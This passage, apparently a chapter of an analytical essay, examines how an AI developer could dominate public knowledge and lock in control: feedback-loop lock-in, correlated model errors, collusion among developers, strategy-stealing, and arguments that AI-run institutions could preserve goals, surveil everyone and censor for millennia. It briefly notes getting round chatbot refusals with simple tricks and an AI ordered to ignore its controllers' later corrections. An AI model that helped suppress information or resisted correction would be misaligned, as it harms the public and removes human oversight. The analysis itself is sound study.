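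In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out when such a loop would fix a false belief in place. Their model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. At each step, every user takes a slightly inaccurate measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's opinion. The AI forms its opinion by combining the users' opinions. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident opinions.

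Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each round trip from the AI to its N − 1 users and back. If it is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually correct early mistakes. If it is 1.1, the echo of an early mistake is nearly 14,000 times as strong after 100 round trips. Evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so it never corrects the mistake.

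With 100 users, lock-in only requires both kinds of trust to be above 0.1. Whether it becomes almost inevitable with a billion users depends largely on how much weight the AI gives each user. If it gives all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI's opinion more than its stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a large group less weight.

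The model also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than users. The false belief comes from chance errors in the early measurements, so the loop doesn't by itself favour the developer. To lock in a belief of its choice, the developer would have to slant the AI's early answers.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small AI model played members of the public and consulted an AI authority on four topics from an online debating forum. Opinions converged near one extreme on every topic. But the researchers told the simulated people to revise their views according to how much they trusted the authority, and gave them no new evidence.

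Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. If the loop exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, especially after a new version trained on more recent human data is released.

The results are mixed. The variety of ideas related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after all three version changes, although some other measures gave unclear results for one change. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two effects were statistically significant. The six measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

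Even a clear fall in variety would not show that anyone had come to believe something false. It might also have happened because people started using a new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily. The model shows that lock-in could happen under certain conditions, but there is no clear evidence in the data so far that it is happening.

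### What makes public knowledge better or worse

Similar loops can improve what people know. In a 2026 article, Forethought argues that people with good information and good tools for reasoning can more easily recognise better information and tools, as happened in the Scientific Revolution. People with bad information find this harder, and a group that benefits from their confusion can keep them confused. Cults, for example, often require members to cut off friends and relatives who ask questions. AI adds more loops. Accurate models produce accurate text for training later models, and early models influence what users expect from an AI and will pay for.

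Several things have kept public knowledge from getting ever worse. Spreading falsehoods takes work, and as the lies get bigger, more people oppose them and fewer are willing to help. People also stop trusting bad sources and invent new ways to check claims. They can compare what they hear with their own experience or with reports from other countries.

Forethought thinks AI could weaken all these correctives. It could do the work of people who refuse to help, change the flow of information faster than people can adapt, and mediate their access to outside evidence. But it could also make checking claims much easier, for instance by tracing them back to their sources or flagging misleading language. Forethought says the effect could go either way. Its article describes plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure how strong they are, so it doesn't show which direction is more likely.

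If public knowledge gets worse, the developer may suffer too, because its own AI would learn from the same unreliable text. Forethought also considers whether a powerful group could keep accurate information for itself while everyone else stays confused. A developer that had solved alignment and kept a private archive might manage this.

The developer could come to dominate public information even if its AI improves public knowledge. If the AI is right about everything people can check, they will come to trust it on things they can't. After ten years of excellent answers, few people would pay for a local newspaper just in case the AI lied about a walkout. If it did lie, the workers would know, but they would need to find someone who could verify their story and be believed by others.

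## What changes if several developers have powerful AI

If several developers had AI of similar power, the workers could take their story to another developer. No developer would have a decisive strategic advantage in this multipolar outcome, so none could remove every source that contradicted it. People could still end up with a false account of the walkout if all the developers gave the same one or if each person listened only to an AI that agreed with them.

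### How rivals expose falsehoods

A rival could win customers by showing that the developer's AI had lied about the walkout, and the rival's AI would be good enough to investigate. Suppose the developer has four rivals, each with a 30% chance of looking into the story and publishing what it finds. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 24%.

Users can also put the same question to two AIs, as people on X already do. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and to a bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Such a contradiction gives the reader a reason to look further, though it doesn't show which bot is right.

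The bots were also fairly useful on their own. In a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with human fact-checkers 55–58% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

### Tools for checking claims and sources

A user who compares chatbots still has to decide which one to believe. AI could help by making it cheap to look up the evidence. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that a good model can research a tweet and write a correction for between one and ten cents, which is trivial if the tweet has thousands of readers.

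One such tool, Community Notes, already works on a large scale on X. Volunteers write short corrections that appear under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

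According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026), one AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed widely in June 2026. That writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind both Grok and Community Notes. It has no special access, and anyone can download its code and the ratings data. But SpaceXAI could have it ignore posts that flatter the company, and human volunteers would then have to write the notes on those posts.

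The system also needs raters who are real people with different views. Outsiders can rerun the scoring, but they can't easily tell who controls an account. A superintelligent AI might run thousands of fake accounts that spend a year disagreeing with one another and then all agree about the walkout. Someone other than the developer would have to check that the raters are real people.

Another tool would trace claims back to their sources. A reader who tapped on a sentence about the walkout would see which article it came from, what that article cited, and so on back to the original evidence. This might reveal that ten articles all relied on one press release from the developer. Even a perfect trace couldn't establish that the first witness told the truth, and errors add up in long chains. If the AI identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets all ten links in a chain right only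 about 60% of the time. Readers therefore need to be able to inspect every link, and several independent organisations need to keep copies of the original records so that nobody can quietly change them.

Forethought also proposes testing AIs for loyalty to their makers. A tester could describe the same walkout twice, once at the company that made the AI and once at a competitor, and compare the answers. If the answers consistently favored its maker, the AI would be biased. Rival developers would be keen to run this test, but they might publish only the results that suited them, so the public would need testers who don't depend on any developer. These testers would have to look like ordinary users, and they would have to keep changing their questions because a developer could train its AI to pass the known ones.

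Most people won't look for these tools, as Forethought admits. Browsers and social networks could build them in, but then their owners could decide what the tools show.

### When all the AIs make the same mistake

Comparing answers from several AIs helps only if they make different mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues suggest having chatbots present several characters with different viewpoints side by side. This may encourage people to think, but the characters usually run on the same model, so they can all repeat its errors.

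Models from different companies share many errors too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, the chance that both do is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for two models from the same family in one of the study's tests, the figure is about 10%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, it is still about 8%. Better models would help more than different ones. If each accepted only 10% of false claims, even a correlation of 0.36 would leave about 4% that both accept. In the test itself, the rate of shared acceptance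 was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

A consistency check can catch some shared errors even if the checker doesn't know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this check, because its answers are consistent.

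Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. A panel of k models is equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Human panels provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

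AI models from different developers could share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

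Results are better where answers are easy to verify. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on six of 198 science questions. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in another maths test, about twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A user who compared the answers would still notice some of those failures, because models can give different wrong answers.

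It is less clear that people absorb these shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting 568 events. The correlation of 0.77 between their errors probably overstates the similarity, because all three models' errors are measured from the same outcomes. After ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on the website Metaculus showed no detectable shift towards the models' errors. However, these forecasters were more accurate than any of the three models, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

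All these studies concern unintentional errors. If a developer trained its AI to give false answers about a walkout, its rivals' models wouldn't automatically repeat them, but they might if they were trained on articles the developer had planted or on its model's answers. Competition should therefore protect the public better against one developer's lies than against errors in data that all developers use.

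### Collusion and common rules

Rivals might also choose not to expose each other, even without a secret agreement, because they share some interests. For example, a rival with its own data centres might not want its workers to hear about a successful walkout elsewhere.

Silence is harder to maintain when more companies must take part. If each developer has an independent 10% chance per year of breaking the silence, five developers have about a 0.5% chance of staying silent for ten years, while two have about a 12% chance, so each merger between developers makes collusion easier. AI might also make collusion more stable, since each developer's AI could monitor what the others publish and retaliate as soon as one broke the agreement.

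A government can control public information even when there are several AI developers by making them all follow the same rules. Chinese AI companies, for example, compete for customers but have to follow the same censorship rules. Foreign AI provides a check only if people can access it. If every government imposed its own version of events and blocked foreign AI, most people would hear only their own government's account of the news, even though the world would have many independent developers.

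### Separate belief communities

Competing developers might also give each group of customers the answers it likes. The research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Convovo used the interface for software developers. The ordinary apps refused to choose, but Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, later used simple tricks to get similar recommendations from them.

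People with different politics are already choosing different AIs. In *@Grok Is This True?*, the users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Reactions to a fact-check also differed by party when people knew it came from Grok.

Sorting can make the models more different. If a developer trains its model on feedback from mostly conservative users, the model may move to the right and attract more conservatives. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses experiments and simulations to show how this could separate models that started out identical. In an experiment that the study draws on, people choosing among four models stayed with their previous one 71% of the time, making them about seven times as likely to pick it as any particular alternative.

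Even users of the same AI can get different answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms with and without its memory of their earlier conversations. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, and ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated politics, and found that Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

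Ozzie Gooen wrote a short speculative story about where this could lead, assuming humanity broadly solves alignment. In 2028, each political camp has its own reasoning AI, and so do some large consulting firms. Tests show that one AI is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a competitor is very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one. People who back the accurate AI earn money by betting against the others, but their advantage shrinks over time. The AIs then compete for people who haven't chosen a side, because committed users cost far more to convert. Eventually most people are stuck with one AI, and each group hands its resources to its AI to manage.

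Unlike a monopoly, this kind of lock-in leaves independent sources that anyone can read, and no single developer decides what everybody believes. But a rival's report on the walkout would convince only the people whose own AI treated it as credible. The developer would have something close to a monopoly over its own followers, but would find it very hard to gain others, because rival AIs would be just as good at keeping their own followers.

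The measured effects are much weaker than those in the story, and a group that was wrong about medicine or engineering would suffer for it. But it could be wrong about a distant walkout for decades without being harmed. A biased AI may also affect people who didn't choose to use it. Forethought points out that people tend to share information bubbles with their colleagues, so an institution can get a distorted picture even if it never adopts such an AI.

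### Copying an attacker's strategy

If one developer set out to dominate public information, the others might be able to protect themselves by copying its strategy. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers a similar contest between humans and an AI with goals of its own. The assumption is that, whatever strategy the AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

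The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt a player, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

The same reasoning applies to groups that have equally good, aligned AI. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the world's resources. Everyone else then amounts to 99 groups of the same size. If the attacker gains influence by buying chips or lobbying governments, each of the other groups can tell its AI to do the same. By symmetry, the attacker should expect to end up with about 1% of the influence. But a developer that already held 60% could also defend its share by copying whatever its challengers tried.

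The assumption can fail under several conditions:

- The others can't see the strategy, or they can't copy it before it succeeds.
- They have the wrong resources. Owning most of the world's houses doesn't help much if the strategy needs chips.
- The attacker is willing to cause a disaster. Its victims can make the same threat, but that doesn't protect them if the attacker cares less about the damage.
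- People don't try to keep their influence. Christiano worries that they may not care about the distant future, or may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.
- People's mistakes hold back their AI. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans without this handicap, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

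Christiano replied to Wei Dai that users don't need to understand the details. They can ask the AI to make them money and keep them in control of it, and leave the planning to the AI. If alignment is solved, this is a good answer to the worry about subtle strategies. But it doesn't help people the attacker has persuaded to give their AI a different instruction.

Persuasion is the greatest threat to the assumption because it can change what the other groups want. A group that loses money to an attacker still has a reason to fight back, but one that is persuaded will use its resources and AI to help the attacker. If every group on the attacker's side converted one more group each month, that side would grow from 1% of the groups to all of them in seven months.

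The other developers could also try to persuade people, so the outcome depends on whether AI is better at changing people's minds or at protecting them from manipulation. The persuasion experiments don't show which, because participants heard only one side. It may be easier to train AI to persuade than to protect, because a developer can measure within minutes whether a conversation has changed someone's mind, but may need years to find out whether the person is better informed.

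Copying can also preserve the balance of power while making public information worse. If the developer lies about the walkout and its rivals respond with equally persuasive lies, none of them gains influence, but the public still doesn't learn what happened.

### How long several developers could stay level

If developers can copy one another successfully, each one's share of power should stay roughly constant, and the balance could last. If copying often fails, one developer will probably get ahead eventually. If the chance of one developer winning were even 2% a year, the chance of still having several after a century would be only 13%. The world could later return to several powerful developers, but the winner would try to prevent that. If it succeeded, the period with several would have been temporary, even if it had lasted for generations.

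Developers' beliefs about copying could upset the balance. Wei Dai points out that if strategy-stealing doesn't work, it may make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop dangerous rivals from arising, or to get governments to coordinate. A developer that thought persuasion favoured the attacker might therefore attack first, even if it only wanted to protect itself.

Keeping developers level also creates risks. A developer that is six months ahead can spend several months testing a new model and still be first, but one that is only two weeks ahead would fall behind if it tested for a month. Unless alignment is solved, keeping the race close could increase the risk that somebody loses control of their AI. Having more developers also means more chances for one of them to misuse it. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least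 one did so in a given year would be almost 10%.

The developers could agree to slow down together, as OpenAI's leaders have proposed. But companies that meet regularly to agree on safety, and monitor each other to enforce their agreements, could use the same arrangements to coordinate what they tell the public. Publishing the agreements and letting outsiders check how companies apply them would make such coordination harder.

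## What would make control last

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over centuries, both for a balance between several developers and for a single winner's control.

| Yearly risk of losing control | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The developer has an even chance of keeping control for a thousand years if the risk of losing it is about 0.07% a year, or one in 1,440. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could confirm a risk that low from experience. A regime with a yearly risk of 0.3% has a 5% chance of surviving its first thousand years, so a thousand years without a collapse would be weak evidence that the regime could last a million years.

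A falling risk of losing control makes indefinite control possible only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The developer then has about a 13% chance of never losing control. If the risk instead falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting level in successive centuries, and so on, the chance of keeping control for 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 1,800, and it keeps shrinking toward zero after that.

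Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that AI could bring the risk down far enough. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, which is less than superintelligence. They argue that institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The founders could first secure enough stability for a few decades, use that time to improve their methods, and then aim for a few centuries.

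Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) adds that the odds favor lock-in over long periods. A society that hasn't locked anything in gets new chances to do so every year, and a few years under rulers who want lock-in could make it permanent.

### What has ended control before

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought governments down, and argue that advanced AI could remove each of them.

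Foreigners have often ended regimes by invading. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also force change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to threaten it. The argument assumes only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it, whereas a first developer might have to impose one on nuclear powers.

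Control can also weaken when a ruler dies. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers this the main reason the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Stalin's successor, Khrushchev, released most of the slave labourers and let some critics publish. Deng Xiaoping, who succeeded Mao after a short power struggle, in practice returned farming to private hands. Caplan argues that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting such suffering. He therefore rejects the idea that these systems changed because they didn't work.

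An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that death matters less, because the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both findings could be right, because most dictators lose power in some other way first, but a regime that avoids all the other dangers still has to replace its leader. If that happens every 25 years, and each successor has a 90% chance of continuing the policy, the policy has about a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too.

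New technologies can favour new values or help them spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect technology to stop changing values in this way once people have invented all the major technologies. Even before then, a dominant coalition could adopt any new technology itself, so a small group would be unlikely to overtake it.

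The remaining cause is rebellion. If loyal AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who could join or allow a rebellion, everyone else would have to defeat the regime by force, which would be hopeless if the regime was much stronger.

Finnveden and colleagues' list gives a good reason not to treat the collapse of every past empire as proof that lasting control is impossible. But they don't claim the list is complete, and a government run by AI could fail in ways no earlier government has.

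### Keeping the goal unchanged

The first part of their argument is that AI could preserve a complicated goal without losing any of it. Written rules preserve such goals badly. People have copied the Bible for centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about technologies invented since. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders of an institution. The institution could then store that AI and start a fresh copy whenever it needed an answer. If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, the institution could even store emulations of the founders.

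Stored data can become corrupted, but the institution can keep several copies and compare them. Suppose it has three. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and every year the institution replaces any copy that differs from the other two. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is

3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 in a million

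That is still too high, because three copies would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in a million years. With five copies, three have to fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100 million, which makes the risk over a million years 1%. Each further pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times less likely.

Computers can protect calculations in a similar way. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common result goes on to the next step. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines as one with a million.

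These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If each year also brought a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that destroyed every copy, the institution would almost certainly lose its goal within a million years, however many copies it had. It would have to store them far apart, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or causing a permanent collapse. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI could survive that on nuclear power.

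Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve a goal almost perfectly. Its ideas for preventing this include adding random noise to an AI's parameters, forcing it to restart at regular intervals and limiting its lifespan. The group expects some of these to fail against a superintelligence, and an AI that could change its own design could remove a built-in restart. Someone would also have to install such limits before the developer took control, or persuade the developer to accept them.

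### Following an old goal in a new world

The second part is carrying out the goal, where error correction helps much less. Suppose the founders told their AI to hide the walkout at the data centre. Two hundred years later, a historian publishes electricity records showing a sudden drop that day, and a novelist invents a similar strike. Even if every copy of the instruction is intact, the AI still has to work out whether the founders would have wanted to suppress the records, the novel, both or neither.

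To do its job, the AI also has to keep learning, which might change its goals. In humans, values seem to be hard to separate from habits and intuitions. If the same is true of an AI, teaching it new facts could occasionally shift its goals, even if researchers had aligned it perfectly at the start.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss it and vote. If their answers depended on the order, the institution would know that something was wrong. Copies that had learned little could supervise copies that had learned a lot, and raise the alarm if the others' reasoning broke a rule that the original treated as absolute.

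A vote works well against random drift but less well if the same argument misleads every copy, and copies of one AI would probably share more errors than today's competing models. A supervisor that knows less may also fail to understand what it is supervising. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some questions might have no clear answer. The institution could then choose a safe but less than ideal option and keep its AI away from the troublesome idea in future. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that new situations rarely arose.

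They are less confident about this part than about the other two, and say they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think it is more likely than not that one could last a trillion years if no aliens interfere, but they consider only a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

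The economist Robin Hanson criticises a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Hanson points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, nations and companies can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it consistently "rots".

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains how this happens. As programmers add features to a program and adapt it to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, until the owners discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, and older companies tend to grow more slowly. Hanson also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states decayed over time. If a world government behaved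 like that, its yearly risk of collapse would rise with age, whereas lasting control requires that risk to fall.

Resetting an AI to an old version removes the accumulated changes, but it doesn't bring back the world that version was built for. An institution could avoid this problem by keeping the world the same. Otherwise it has to adapt, and Hanson argues in *More Than Death, Fear Decay* that most complex systems decay as they adapt. A car can last indefinitely if its owner keeps replacing worn parts, but a company's parts are rarely so easy to replace. A superintelligence might be much better than human programmers at rewriting itself from scratch, but it would have to carry its goal over correctly each time.

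Even a perfectly loyal AI can't stop its controllers from changing their minds, and if they decide to tell the truth about the walkout, it will help them. Suppose five executives share control, any one of them could publish the secret records, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one of them publishes within 14 years is about 50%. Requiring all five to agree would prevent this, but it could leave them unable to respond to a crisis. If they quarrelled, each might use the secrets against the others.

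The executives could remove this risk by ordering the AI to ignore any later change of mind, including their own. But they would then no longer control the AI and couldn't correct a mistake in their instructions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could never change.

### Enforcing the goal

The third part is preventing anyone from disrupting the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Their argument therefore applies only to a developer that has already defeated its rivals and its own government. A developer without that dominance could store perfect copies of its goal and still be unable to make anyone obey it.

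Such a developer could have far more AI systems than there are people, and at worst could assign one to watch each person all the time. By one rough estimate, renting enough chips to match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times what the world economy produced. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. After a 100-fold fall, watching everyone would cost $7 trillion a year, and the economy might be much larger by then.

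Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need much censorship. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it, and from escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. Dictators suppress ideas that could turn their soldiers and officials against them, but loyal AI could do the work of soldiers and officials whatever the public believed. The institution would still need to censor knowledge of dangerous technologies and arguments that might cause the AI's goals to drift.

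So a developer with completely secure power might have little practical reason to hide the walkout, though it could easily do so out of pride or shame. But if a developer needs to hide things to stay in power, its power isn't secure, and its control of information is less likely to last.

Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity. An attack that would do limited damage in a world with many independent governments might cause a worldwide failure if one institution ran everything. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be as powerful as the institution, but think first contact is probably billions of years away.

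Karnofsky supports much of this argument, though he calls an earlier version "pretty hand-wavy". He expects advanced technology to reduce several sources of change, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' inability to see everything that happens. Competition between societies seems harder to remove, because rivals can use the same technology. It might end if one country got far enough ahead in an explosion of research, if the great powers divided up space and kept to the agreement, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this. Hanson thinks only a very fast takeoff could let one power dominate the world, and he doubts one will happen.

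The outcome of competition can also be predictable. Karnofsky describes a future in which no government controls everything, but the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings gradually take over because they win conflicts. In that case, the first developer would lose control, but nobody else would be free to shape the future either.

### Facts people can rediscover and records they can't

Information that people can rediscover by studying nature is much harder to suppress permanently than information that exists only in records. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and few scientists noticed. In 1900, several botanists found the same laws independently. If every copy of Mendel's paper had burned, biologists would still have discovered the laws, but they might never have known that Mendel had found them first. In 1562, the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned many of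 the books of the Maya in Yucatán. Scholars know of only four surviving Maya books, and they cannot recover the contents of the lost ones by experiment.

Suppose the developer wants to hide the fact that a chemical from its chip factories causes cancer. Anyone who counts the cases near the factories could discover it. If a million people have the necessary skills, and each has a one in a million chance of discovering it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will discover it that year. For even odds of keeping the secret for a thousand years, each person's yearly chance would have to be less than one in 1.4 billion. The developer could get it that low only by preventing people from collecting health records, comparing them or telling anyone the result. It would also have to restrict research on other diseases, because someone studying those might notice the pattern by accident.

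The walkout is different because the yearly risk of exposure falls over time, as it must if the secret is to last. The risk is high at first, when hundreds of people remember what happened. But documents the developer destroys can't be recovered, and the last witness will probably be dead within a century. Some risk remains, since a hidden diary might turn up, but later generations can't repeat the walkout to check what happened.

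The developer might preserve the evidence by censoring it. To block every mention of the walkout, the developer's AI needs a description of what to block, and error correction would keep that description intact for as long as the censorship lasted. If the description leaked, it could reveal the walkout long after everybody else had forgotten it. The developer could delete the description and rely on a vaguer rule, such as blocking all stories about strikes. Or it could delete everything and hope that no other evidence survived, but then it would no longer know what it had hidden.

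New events happen every day, so the developer would also have to keep creating new secrets, each most at risk of exposure in its early years. If it hid 100 events a year and each had a 1% chance of coming out eventually, one secret would come out per year on average. A single exposure might do little harm, but a steady series could lead people to distrust the official history.

To control information completely, the developer would have to stop independent inquiry, including inquiry that might benefit it. An outsider who studied the cancer cases might also discover how to prevent them. If superintelligent AI could do all the useful research, the developer wouldn't need outsiders for that. But it would still lose the people who might notice that its AI was wrong. And unless the developer kept a private archive, its next AI might learn from the developer's own false history.

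### What the controller can't find out

Dictators often don't know what their subjects think. In December 1989, four days before his execution, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had gathered in Bucharest. Crowds had cheered him in the same square before, but this one jeered, and film shows his surprise.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained this kind of mistake in a 1998 book. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they really think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) calls this insecurity the "dictator's dilemma" and starts from it to explain how dictatorships behave.

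Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, use a simple model to test whether repression really makes rulers less secure. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. People always cheer a popular ruler, but frightened people may also cheer an unpopular one. If p is the chance, before the signal, that the ruler is popular, and q is the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler, the chance that a ruler who gets cheers is really popular is

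p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose 40% of citizens support the ruler, and all of them cheer in public. In a mild regime where 10% of the other citizens also cheer, a person who cheers has an 87% chance of being a supporter. In a harsh regime where 90% of the others cheer, that chance is only 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering.

But more repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure. Harsh regimes also have security forces ready, which makes it easier to stop a revolt before it starts. In the model, a very repressive ruler sends them out every time and survives. The cheers in a mild regime are usually genuine, so a ruler who gets them can safely do nothing. Rulers in between can be in the most danger, because they may gamble that the cheers are genuine while the opposition gambles that they aren't.

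If a developer had loyal machines that could stop any revolt using almost no resources, it could keep them on guard all the time. Like a very repressive ruler, it wouldn't need to know who supported it. This works only if machines do the enforcing. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime can detect a threat and still fail to stop it, because the people it sends can shirk, defect or disobey.

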